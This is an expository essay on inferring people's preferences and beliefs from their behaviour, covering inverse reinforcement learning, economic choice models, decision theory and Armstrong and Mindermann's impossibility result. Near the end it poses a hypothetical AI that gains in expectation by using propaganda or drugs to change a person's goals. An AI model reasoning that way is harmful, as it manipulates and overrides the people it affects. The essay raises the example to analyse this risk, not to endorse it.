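Her choices in her present circumstances cannot distinguish the three accounts, which differ on whether a year staying in the country is better for her than a year staying in town. If she became more patient, so that $\gamma$ rose to 0.8, the log-odds of choosing the country would be $\ln 3 + 0.3\varphi$. An observer who saw how often she then chose the country could solve for $\varphi$ and recover all four rewards up to a constant. The observer could also recover them if her patience stayed the same but the housing market changed so that most moves fell through.

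Cao and colleagues state when a second set of observations is enough. Let the second setting have discount rate $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $\tilde T$. The pair of settings is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side describes a change in reward that leaves behaviour in one setting untouched. The condition requires that no such change, apart from adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both. When it holds, the two policies either fix the reward up to a constant or fit no common reward at all.

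For the woman's two states, any two different discount rates meet the condition when her moves always succeed. The condition fails in the table's last row because the unreliable moves exactly cancel the effect of greater patience on her choices, so every account again predicts 75 per cent. Two settings that barely differ also make the estimate of $\varphi$ sensitive to measurement error. If the second discount rate were 0.51, an error of two percentage points in the measured frequency would shift the estimate by about 11.

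The theorem also requires the reward to be the same in both settings, and an observer cannot change a person's patience at will. An observer who instead compares two people with different discount rates must assume that they want the same things. Changing the consequences of actions is easier, but the observer must know that the person understands the change. Cao and colleagues also assume that the noise level is known. If it is unknown, the scale of the rewards cannot be determined, as with the man choosing between the road and the bus.

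### Assumptions in place of a second setting

An observer with only one setting can narrow the answer by assuming limits on the reward. If the woman's reward depends only on where she lives, for instance, only the middle account remains. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this kind of restriction works. They also show that a deadline can help, if the reward stays the same from year to year and the observer knows what the end is worth. In the woman's last year before emigrating, her choice doesn't affect her future, so it reflects only the immediate reward. She would then move from town to the country 75, 50 or 96 per cent of the time on the three accounts respectively. The ambiguity returns if the reward may change at each step, even when the end is fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that fit in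 that case and uses assumptions about their structure, such as sparsity, to choose among them.

Economists had already studied the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines is a standard example. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choice frequencies determine the rewards except for one unknown number in each state. They resolve this with an anchor action in each state, whose reward the researcher already knows or sets to zero. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. The frequencies then determine all the other rewards.

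Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not limit which preferences the model can represent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous". The woman's case supports the warning, because it shows that an anchor that is harmless for describing behaviour can be badly wrong for predicting it elsewhere. Suppose an economist sets the reward for staying put to zero in both places. This forces $\varphi$ to −2.20, and the model still reproduces her 75 per cent exactly. But if she simply likes living in the country, the economist will predict that a more patient version of her chooses the country 61 per cent of the time, when the right figure is 85 per cent.

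So far the discount rate has been taken as known. If it isn't, even someone who accepts that only the place matters cannot tell how much the woman likes the country. A liking of 2.20 with a discount rate of 0.5 produces the same choices as a liking of 1.22 with a rate of 0.9. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) traces the general result to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar, and separates the liking from the discount rate by restricting the shape of the payoff function. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) favours assumptions that some payoffs are equal. The observer then looks for cases where an action's later consequences differ but its immediate payoff does not, and measures how strongly choices respond to the difference.

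### Which ambiguities matter

These differences don't matter for many uses of a reward function. In an example from the survey of dynamic discrete choice, Google researchers fitted a model to 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Any reward function that leads to the same best routes would work equally well for recommending routes on the same roads.

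Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of each kind would leave unknown about a person's preferences, and whether that data would be enough to find the best policy in the environment it came from.

| What the observer has | What stays open about the reward | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
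| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action | Yes |
| Choices among gambles over whole courses of events | Scale, and shaping with equal potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of events | Nothing about events that can happen | Yes |
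| Exact comparisons of any stretches of events | Scale at least, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero | Not when outcomes depend on chance |

Noisy comparisons of short stretches reveal the most about rewards because they include comparing a single step with nothing happening. If people can make that comparison, and a logit model with known precision describes how they make it, their choices determine the reward for each individual step. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever neither kind already contains the other's information. They expect observing people in several environments to help more, because within one environment most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities.

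Shifting reward between an action's possible results is harmless in one environment and can be disastrous in another. Suppose an angler fishes a lake where half of all trips end in a catch, and his behaviour shows that a trip is worth 5 to him on average. He might value a catch at 10 and an empty net at 0, but his behaviour is equally consistent with valuing a catch at 0 and an empty net at 10. At a lake where nine trips in ten succeed, a trip would be worth 9 to him under the first valuation and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment changes the probabilities, a reward function that fits the old behaviour could assign an action any average reward. The theorem applies only if rewards depend on how an action turns out, as human preferences often do.

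Economists often want predictions of this kind. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate, so economists could not read the effect of a lower tax directly from past sales. The survey describes how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to simulate other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off. Such a forecast depends on the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences from those that fit the data. The survey also cites recent work showing that some forecasts don't require this choice, because they are the same for every reward that fits, as in the last row of the woman's table.

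Preferences can be even harder to identify when people respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader who adopts a policy and a follower who gives the best reply to it. An observer who sees one fixed pair of policies cannot recover the follower's exact reward when the equations linking reward to behaviour have more than one solution. The paper therefore looks instead for a reward that reproduces approximately the same best replies, and finds that even this can be impossible to find, whatever policy the leader adopts.

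## Separating what people want from what they believe

A woman looks at a grey sky and takes her umbrella. She may think the chance of rain is 20 per cent and rate the misery of getting soaked at 10. Or she may think the chance is 50 per cent and rate the misery at 4. In both cases she expects to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so she carries it whenever carrying it bothers her by less than 2. Someone who watched her for years under the same grey sky couldn't tell which of the two explanations was right.

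The results on purchases, gambles and repeated decisions assume that the person's beliefs are known. If the observer has to infer those too, the difficulty with the man and the alley returns. A friend who knows the real chance of rain may still not know whether someone should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much they mind getting wet.

### Why more choices do not help

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a person gives to state $s$ of the world, and $u(s,x)$ the utility of option $x$ in that state. She chooses by the sum of $p(s)u(s,x)$ over all states. For any other probabilities $q$ that are positive wherever $p$ is,

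$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x)\right].$$

An observer can therefore replace her probabilities $p$ with almost any others, $q$, and multiply the utilities in each state by $p(s)/q(s)$. Every option keeps the same expected utility, so her choices don't change. With $p = (0.2, 0.8)$ for rain and dry weather and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the multipliers are 0.4 and 1.6. If carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1, the expected utilities are as follows.

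| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it, 20% chance of rain | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leaves it, 20% chance of rain | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Carries it, 50% chance of rain | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Leaves it, 50% chance of rain | −4 | 0 | −2 |

The lower half of the table describes a woman who finds an umbrella four times as annoying on a dry day as on a wet one, which is a plausible way to feel.

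Bets on the weather don't separate her beliefs from her preferences, because the same multipliers apply to the prizes. Suppose £5 adds 1 to her utility in any weather and she thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent. A bet that pays £5 if it rains is then worth 0.2 to her, and one that pays £5 if it stays dry is worth 0.8. The bets are worth the same to her if she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent but £5 adds 0.4 to her utility on a wet day and 1.6 on a dry one.

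It would help if something changed her beliefs without changing her wants, as rainfall helped identify Koopmans's demand equation. Suppose she hears a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain and believes it, and the umbrella is equally annoying in all weathers. She will then put up with a nuisance of up to 4 units if a soaking is 10 units bad for her, and up to 1.6 if it is 4 units bad. But the observer has to know that she has adopted the forecaster's figure.

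### Prizes that are worth the same in every state

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived a unique set of probabilities from choices alone. His theorem concerns a person who ranks acts, where an act determines what she gets in each state of the world. If her ranking meets certain consistency conditions, expected utility describes it, with one set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. Her choices between bets reveal her probabilities. If she prefers a bet that pays £5 in dry weather to one that pays £5 in rain, she thinks dry weather is more likely.

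That conclusion follows only if £5 is worth the same to her in either weather. Savage gives each prize the same utility in every state. Different pairs of probabilities and utilities fit her choices, and his theorem identifies the only pair whose utilities don't vary with the state.

Robert Aumann put the difficulty to Savage in a 1971 letter. In his example, a man's wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's method, he would seem to think her survival more likely than not. Savage replied that a full description of a prize should include whether the wife is alive. But his theorem then requires the man to rank acts that give him a living wife even if she dies.

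Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, showed that the problem remains even if the person's choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 in another, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both, she thinks the two states equally likely. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second. If a yen is worth the same to her in both, she gives the first state a probability of 60 per cent. Her choices don't show which currency, if either, is worth the same to her in both states.

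### Actions that change the odds

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a remedy that doesn't need a prize of constant value, and Edi Karni later developed several versions of it. Both consider people who can influence which state occurs. In Karni's versions, a person ranks combinations of an action and a bet.

Suppose a student with an exam tomorrow is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if she passes and one that pays £10 if she fails. She may think she has a 1/2 chance of passing and value the money equally in both cases. Or she may think she has a 2/3 chance of passing and value money twice as much if she fails. Her choice of bets after an evening's revision might not show which explanation is right. Revision could raise her chance of passing from 1/2 to 2/3 under the first explanation and from 2/3 to 4/5 under the second, and under both she would then be indifferent between £10 for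 passing and £20 for failing.

Comparing the revision with an evening out does separate them. An observer first attaches prizes so that the two evenings appeal to her equally. He then adds £10 for passing to the evening of revision, and asks how much more for passing he must add to the evening out to restore the balance. If she values small sums in proportion, the answer shows how many times likelier she thinks revision makes a pass. Call this number $A$, and let $B$ be the matching number for prizes for failing. If $p$ is her chance of passing without revision, her chances with revision are $Ap$ and $B(1-p)$. These must add up to one, so

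$$p = \frac{1-B}{A-B}.$$

The student with even chances would ask for £13.33, so $A$ would be 4/3 and $B$ would be 2/3, which gives $p = 1/2$. The confident student would ask for £12, so $A$ would be 1.2 and $B$ would be 0.6, which gives $p = 2/3$. The value of money to her cancels out because each comparison is between the same result after two different evenings.

The method assumes that revising doesn't change what money is worth to her after a pass or a fail. With three possible outcomes, the observer needs three actions, and no action's odds can be a weighted average of the other two's. He can't use the method for events that nobody can influence, such as rain.

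### Jeffrey and Bolker's weaker result

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey replaced Savage's separate lists of states, acts and prizes with propositions, such as "it rains and I have my umbrella". In his theory, a person prefers the proposition she would rather learn is true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Since a proposition can include the weather along with the prize, the prize doesn't need to have the same value in all weather.

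Ethan Bolker worked out how much such preferences determine. Set the value of learning nothing new at 0. If probabilities $P$ and values $V$ fit a person's preferences, then so do

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,[1 + cV(X)], \qquad V'(X) = \frac{V(X)}{1 + cV(X)}$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1+cV(X)$ positive for every proposition. Suppose a woman gives even chances to a picnic going well, worth 1 to her, and going badly, worth −1. With $c = 1/2$, the chances become 75 and 25 per cent and the values 2/3 and −2. The average is still zero. Her preferences could be those of someone with no strong expectations or those of an optimist who would take failure harder.

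The relative odds of two equally valuable propositions are the same in every version. If her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only $c = 0$ keeps all the probabilities positive, so her probabilities are unique. But this is a strong assumption, since it means that for any good prospect there is another arbitrarily many times better, and for any bad prospect another arbitrarily many times worse.

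### Inferring both from a walk to lunch

People guess each other's beliefs and wants all the time, often from a few seconds of movement. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed 16 people animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spaces for Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. In one animation, the student sees the Korean truck in the near space, walks past it, looks round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space and goes back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appeared, viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building.

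Baker and colleagues reproduced these judgements with a model that they call Bayesian theory of mind. It assumes that the student notices everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by the rules of probability, and usually does what best serves his wants given those beliefs and a small cost for every step. It then works backwards from the path by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{beliefs, wants} \mid \text{path}) \propto \Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{beliefs, wants}) \times \Pr(\text{beliefs, wants}).$$

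Across 73 scenes, the model's estimates correlated with the viewers' average ratings at 0.91 for wants and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was scored 0.72 for wants and about zero for beliefs. A simple rule based on the direction of movement matched the belief ratings almost as well as the full model, at 0.77, but did worse on wants, at 0.62.

The building makes the inference possible because the observer knows when the student learns what is behind it. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, he might have liked Korean food best, or preferred Mexican and thought the Mexican truck wasn't there. The detour is more informative, but part of the umbrella problem remains. He should make it if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much better that lunch would be, outweighs the effort of the walk. He would therefore walk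 round the building as readily for a small chance of a much better lunch as for a large chance of a slightly better one. The model chooses between such combinations of beliefs and wants using the last term in the formula, the prior, which spreads probability roughly evenly over a grid of the possibilities.

The viewers evidently made similar assumptions. The experiment doesn't show whether these assumptions hold for real students, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 scenes because no rational student would have taken the paths they showed.

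### A player's mistaken idea of the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead hold a player's wants fixed and infer her beliefs about how a game responds to the controls. They give her tasks whose rewards they know, and assume that she chooses nearly optimally for the game as she imagines it, with logit noise. Their algorithm searches for the imagined game that would make her actual play most probable.

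Even when the rewards are known, several different beliefs about how the game works can explain the same play. If the player has only one target, her play can be explained by a belief that any button she presses will take her there. Giving her many targets rules this out, because one set of beliefs about the controls has to explain her play on all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the search to beliefs close to how the game really works. This helped when a player's mistake was the same everywhere on the board, but had mixed results when the mistake varied from place to place.

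They first tested the method on simulated players, whose beliefs they could choose. One player navigated a grid with scrambled controls. Another steered as though objects had no inertia, and the algorithm recovered exactly that belief. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the player understands the controls, so it learned the wrong rewards from a player with scrambled controls. It learned accurate rewards when given the beliefs the algorithm had found. Estimating rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

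Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. The imagined game that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real one, as if they had underestimated the forces on the craft. Software then used the imagined game to work out where a player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

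This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The software also made the craft fly about 30 per cent more slowly, which might help even a novice with perfectly accurate beliefs. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how something works and still plan with a simplified version of it, which would be an error of planning rather than belief. A player told to land between the flags usually wants to, but outside a game an observer seldom gets to set the goal, as with the man walking home on the main road.

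### Implications that a person misses

People can also fail to see how the facts they bet on are related. Economists usually list the possible states themselves and assume the person uses the same list. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, construct the person's own list, her subjective state space, from her bets on statements in ordinary language.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's main example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. 85 per cent of the people who read about her thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Suppose one of them gives the combination a probability of 1/2 and "bank teller" a probability of 1/4. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show two ways to represent her view. In one, her probabilities are consistent, but her list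 of possible states includes an impossible one, in which Linda is a feminist bank teller and not a bank teller. In the other, her list is logically sound, but she thinks a set of states is less likely than one of its members. They prove that a large class of mistakes can be represented in either way, so bets alone often can't show whether a person's logic or sense of probability is at fault.

Bets can show which implication she misses. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin say that someone understands that one statement implies another if at least one model of her beliefs respects the implication. They prove that such a model exists unless she would rather bet on the first statement than on the second. A bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, so she has no reason to prefer the narrower bet as long as the prize is never unwelcome, even if how much she enjoys it depends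 on Linda's life. The exact probabilities are less secure because Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, like Savage, assume that every winning bet pays the same amount of utility.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's method also applies to rules that people have been told. In an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, a person and two computers vote on the colour of a ball that only the computers can see. Both computers vote red if the ball is red, and each sometimes votes blue if it is blue. The person's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so she can safely vote blue every time. After 40 rounds, 80 per cent of people were still voting red more than 15 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the votes might think that they liked red. An observer who also saw their bets could use the method to find the largest part of the rules that a person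 reasons with correctly. That part might include "the ball is either red or blue" and leave out "if my vote counts, the ball is blue".

### The world model of a capable agent

A theorem from 2025 shows how much an observer can learn about an agent's world model if the goals are known. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent, human or artificial, that accepts any goal from a large family, such as reaching one place, then a second, then a third. Its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for goals of up to $n$ steps in sequence. They prove that its policy then determines the probability $P$ that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

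$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof makes the agent choose between two goals. For example, it might have to commit in advance either to opening a sticky door in at most 30 of 100 attempts or to opening it in more than 30. The choice shows which goal it is better placed to achieve, and varying the number 30 gives an estimate of how often the door opens. If the door opens half the time, the error in this estimate is at most about 7 percentage points for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle 101 steps, and about 24 for one that can handle 11. Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that care only about the immediate result of their first action, even perfect success at their goals places no limit on what the probabilities could be.

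They tested the method on trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it.

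The theorem recovers how the world works, because an agent could not succeed so widely without having learned it. To recover a person's false beliefs, Richens and colleagues add a version in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model. This version assumes less about the agent than Savage does, but the observer still has to know the agent's goals.

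People meet these conditions in some areas of life. A taxi driver can take a passenger anywhere in town and improvise round a closed road, so her routes probably reveal how she thinks the streets connect. But nobody does well at every long chain of goals, and the procedure needs to know what a person would do for each goal in each situation. People learn during the test, so a man who walks through the alley once may come out with different beliefs about it. He may also follow his own wishes and take the main road, even after agreeing to get home as fast as he can. The procedure might also miss rare dangers. With 101 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, its estimate of a 1 per cent chance can be off by as much as 1.5 percentage points, so it might not distinguish a man who fears a one-in-a-hundred chance of robbery from one who fears no robbery at all.

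### Choices in unfamiliar circumstances

Someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour may not need to know which beliefs lie behind it if the candidate beliefs all predict the same choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that beliefs which predict the same choices in familiar circumstances can soon predict different ones in new circumstances. They assume that the observer sees what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the results of each of its options in familiar circumstances.

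Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent, so the system prefers A. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and two in five patients have high readings. A second drug is then introduced that gives every patient a high reading. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match everything seen before this change. In one, A would now succeed for 80 per cent of patients and B for 20 per cent, while in the other, A would succeed for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. The system could have learned either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

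They also prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. For two treatments whose results are simply success or failure, the advantage that the system sees in A must be at least

$$P_A(\text{high reading, success}) + P_B(\text{high reading, failure}) - 1.$$

In the example, this lower bound is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out either option. No results could have made it positive, because the two probabilities would have to add up to more than 1, and with only 40 per cent of patients having high readings they could add up to at most 0.8. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients had already had high readings, and that a high reading had occurred together with success in 70 per cent of all cases under A and with failure in 50 per cent of all cases under B. A's advantage would then be at least 0.2, and the observer could rule out B. Behaviour supports predictions about new circumstances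 more strongly the more the old circumstances resembled them.

Grounding is a reasonable assumption for everyday activities with quick results, such as cooking or driving to work. It is least reasonable for options people avoid, since a man who never enters the alley never finds out that it is safe. An observer also usually cannot see what a person is trying to maximise. The negative half of the result therefore applies more strongly to people than to the medical system. Even if an observer knows a person's aims, and the person's everyday beliefs are accurate, that may not be enough to predict their choices in new circumstances. An observer who has to infer the aims, or allow for mistaken beliefs, has more possible combinations of aims and beliefs to consider.

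## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A man always smokes at the pub and never at home. He may enjoy cigarettes in company, or he may want to quit but lose his resolve when his friends light up. His doctor needs to know which, because keeping him from smoking at the pub would help him do what he wants if he is trying to quit, but would otherwise spoil his evenings.

Most methods for inferring beliefs assume that people act sensibly on what they want and believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and proved that the smoker's behaviour is then compatible with any wants. They also argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't help. This work led Armstrong to look for preferences in people's world models.

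### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense and all of their errors. The pair fits the person's actual policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer in the theorem already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would add nothing. Because a state can include everything that has happened so far, this policy also covers what the smoker would answer if his doctor asked him about smoking.

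The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ from every reward function. Then $p(R)=\pi$, so $R$ fits the behaviour.

The smoker has two states and two actions, which allow four policies. If each of the four rewards is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns a policy to each of them. For any given reward function, a planner fits the smoker's behaviour if it assigns his policy to that function, whatever it assigns to the other 15. Every reward function therefore fits his behaviour with exactly $4^{15}$ planners, or just over a billion. An observer who began by treating all pairs of planner and reward function as equally likely would still consider all 16 reward functions equally likely after seeing what he does.

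If the woman who keeps choosing the country chooses well in both her current housing market and a second one, watching her in the second could settle what she wants. A second environment doesn't help with the smoker, because a planner can make different mistakes in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

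### Five accounts of one smoker

Here are five of the pairs that fit the smoker. Each lists the reward for refraining before the reward for smoking.

| Account | Rewards at home | Rewards at the pub | How he chooses | What would be best for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Refrains at home and smokes at the pub, whatever the rewards | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | What he does now |
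| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | The opposite of what he does now |
| Weak-willed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward at home, smokes at the pub regardless | Never smoking |
| Weak-willed, with both parts negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward at home, smokes at the pub regardless | Always smoking |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them from the person's policy alone. The indifferent planner produces that policy whatever the rewards are, and its reward function is zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives -1 for whatever the person actually does.

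The same reversal works on any account, however sensible. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward function $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

because the two minus signs cancel. If the smoker's behaviour fits a man who hates smoking but gives in at the pub, it also fits a man who loves smoking and gets it wrong at home.

### What ignorance could cost

Suppose the doctor has to choose for the smoker without knowing which account is true. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy $\pi$ that the doctor adopts,

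$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Some reward function makes her policy at least half as bad as the worst choice anyone could make.

The half can be derived from a single evening. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the doctor always makes him refrain, her regret could be 2, since he might value smoking at 1 and refraining at −1. If she tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average in that case, and her regret is at most 1. No other odds guarantee a smaller regret, because they would make one action less likely than the other, and that might be the action he wants.

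The ambiguity also matters to anyone who can change what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that can use propaganda or drugs to make someone pursue a different goal. The person's new behaviour fits two explanations equally well. Either the system has overridden what they want, or they wanted this all along in such circumstances. Suppose the system thinks the second explanation is only 1 per cent likely, and would score 1 by leaving the person alone. If interfering scores 0.95 under the first explanation and 10 under the second, its expected score is about 1.04, so the system gains by interfering.

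### Simple explanations

When too many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. An observer who favours simplicity might, for example, halve the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. This doesn't eliminate the absurd planners, because they are very simple.

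The proof has two steps. Given any pair that fits, a program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one short instruction. Given the policy, another short instruction produces a degenerate pair, such as "do this whatever the rewards are", together with a reward of zero. Write $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity, $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner and $c$ for the length of the extra instructions. Then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

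$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

This holds even when $(p,R)$ is the shortest pair, so the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts are each at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest. Negating both parts of a pair also adds at most $c$ bits.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of the smoker and every other account takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the instructions in the proof to be short. These instructions are short in ordinary languages, because finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But a language with a special symbol for the right answer would be no use to an observer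 who didn't already know the answer.

Another possible remedy is to count running time as well as length. To find the best of $k$ actions, the greedy account runs the person's policy $k$ times, once for each action, while the indifferent account runs it only once. If the measure adds the logarithm of the running time, this repetition adds only about ten bits for a thousand actions. If it adds the running time itself, the penalty is large, but Armstrong and Mindermann avoid it with a planner that can read the reward function's program. This planner detects that the function simply rewards whatever the policy would do, so it runs the policy once.

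Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't work either, since the indifferent account has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy account has a very simple planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex also fails, because a planner and reward function can follow the indifferent account at home and the greedy account at the pub, with the complexity divided between them to meet the requirement.

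### Whether the sensible account is longer

The proof shows that the degenerate accounts are close to the shortest, but not that the sensible account is any longer. Even a small difference in length would matter. If the weak-willed account were 20 bits shorter than the indifferent one, an observer who halves an account's odds for each extra bit would favour it by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible account to be well above the minimum length. They call this a conjecture and say they cannot prove it without a formal definition of "sensible".

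They give three arguments for it. The first is that a sensible planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for wine and for chocolate. This makes the sensible account long, but the person's policy is long too, because it already contains the effects of every bias. The second is that even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many further choices to reach a sensible account, and people make those choices differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The third is that philosophers and economists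 have long looked for a simple rule that extracts wants from behaviour without finding one.

How much length the disagreements add depends on how many independent choices they involve. Picking one of a million sensible accounts takes 20 bits, while making a thousand independent yes-or-no judgements takes a thousand bits. Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate the added length.

A natural reply is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour probably has separate parts for goals and for how the person pursues them. A program with these two parts might be far shorter than a list of what the smoker would do in every possible situation, just as a chess program is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position. If the two parts match the sensible reward function and planner, the conjecture is false, and the sensible account may even be the shortest.

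This reply could favour the sensible account over the degenerate ones, but by at most $c$ bits. Whatever shortens the description of the smoker's policy also shortens the degenerate accounts, because they can contain the same program with a short addition. More importantly, the negated account is just as modular. A program that seeks high numbers and gives refraining a 1 is about as long as one that seeks low numbers and gives refraining a −1, so length is little evidence of whether the man wants to smoke. The observer also has to know which part of the program holds the goals, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player.

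### Agreement about other people's mistakes

If a man locks himself out of his house, nobody concludes that he wanted to be locked out. People distinguish one another's wants from their mistakes all the time, and often agree on which is which. This looks like evidence that behaviour reveals more than the theorem allows.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too. A person's behaviour fits every conclusion about what they want, so if observers reach the same conclusions, they must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and people can't have learned them from behaviour alone. The answer is correct, but it leaves open whether the shared assumptions are right. Most people would probably side with a smoker who says he wants to quit, but their agreement shows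 only that they all give his words more weight than his visits to the pub.

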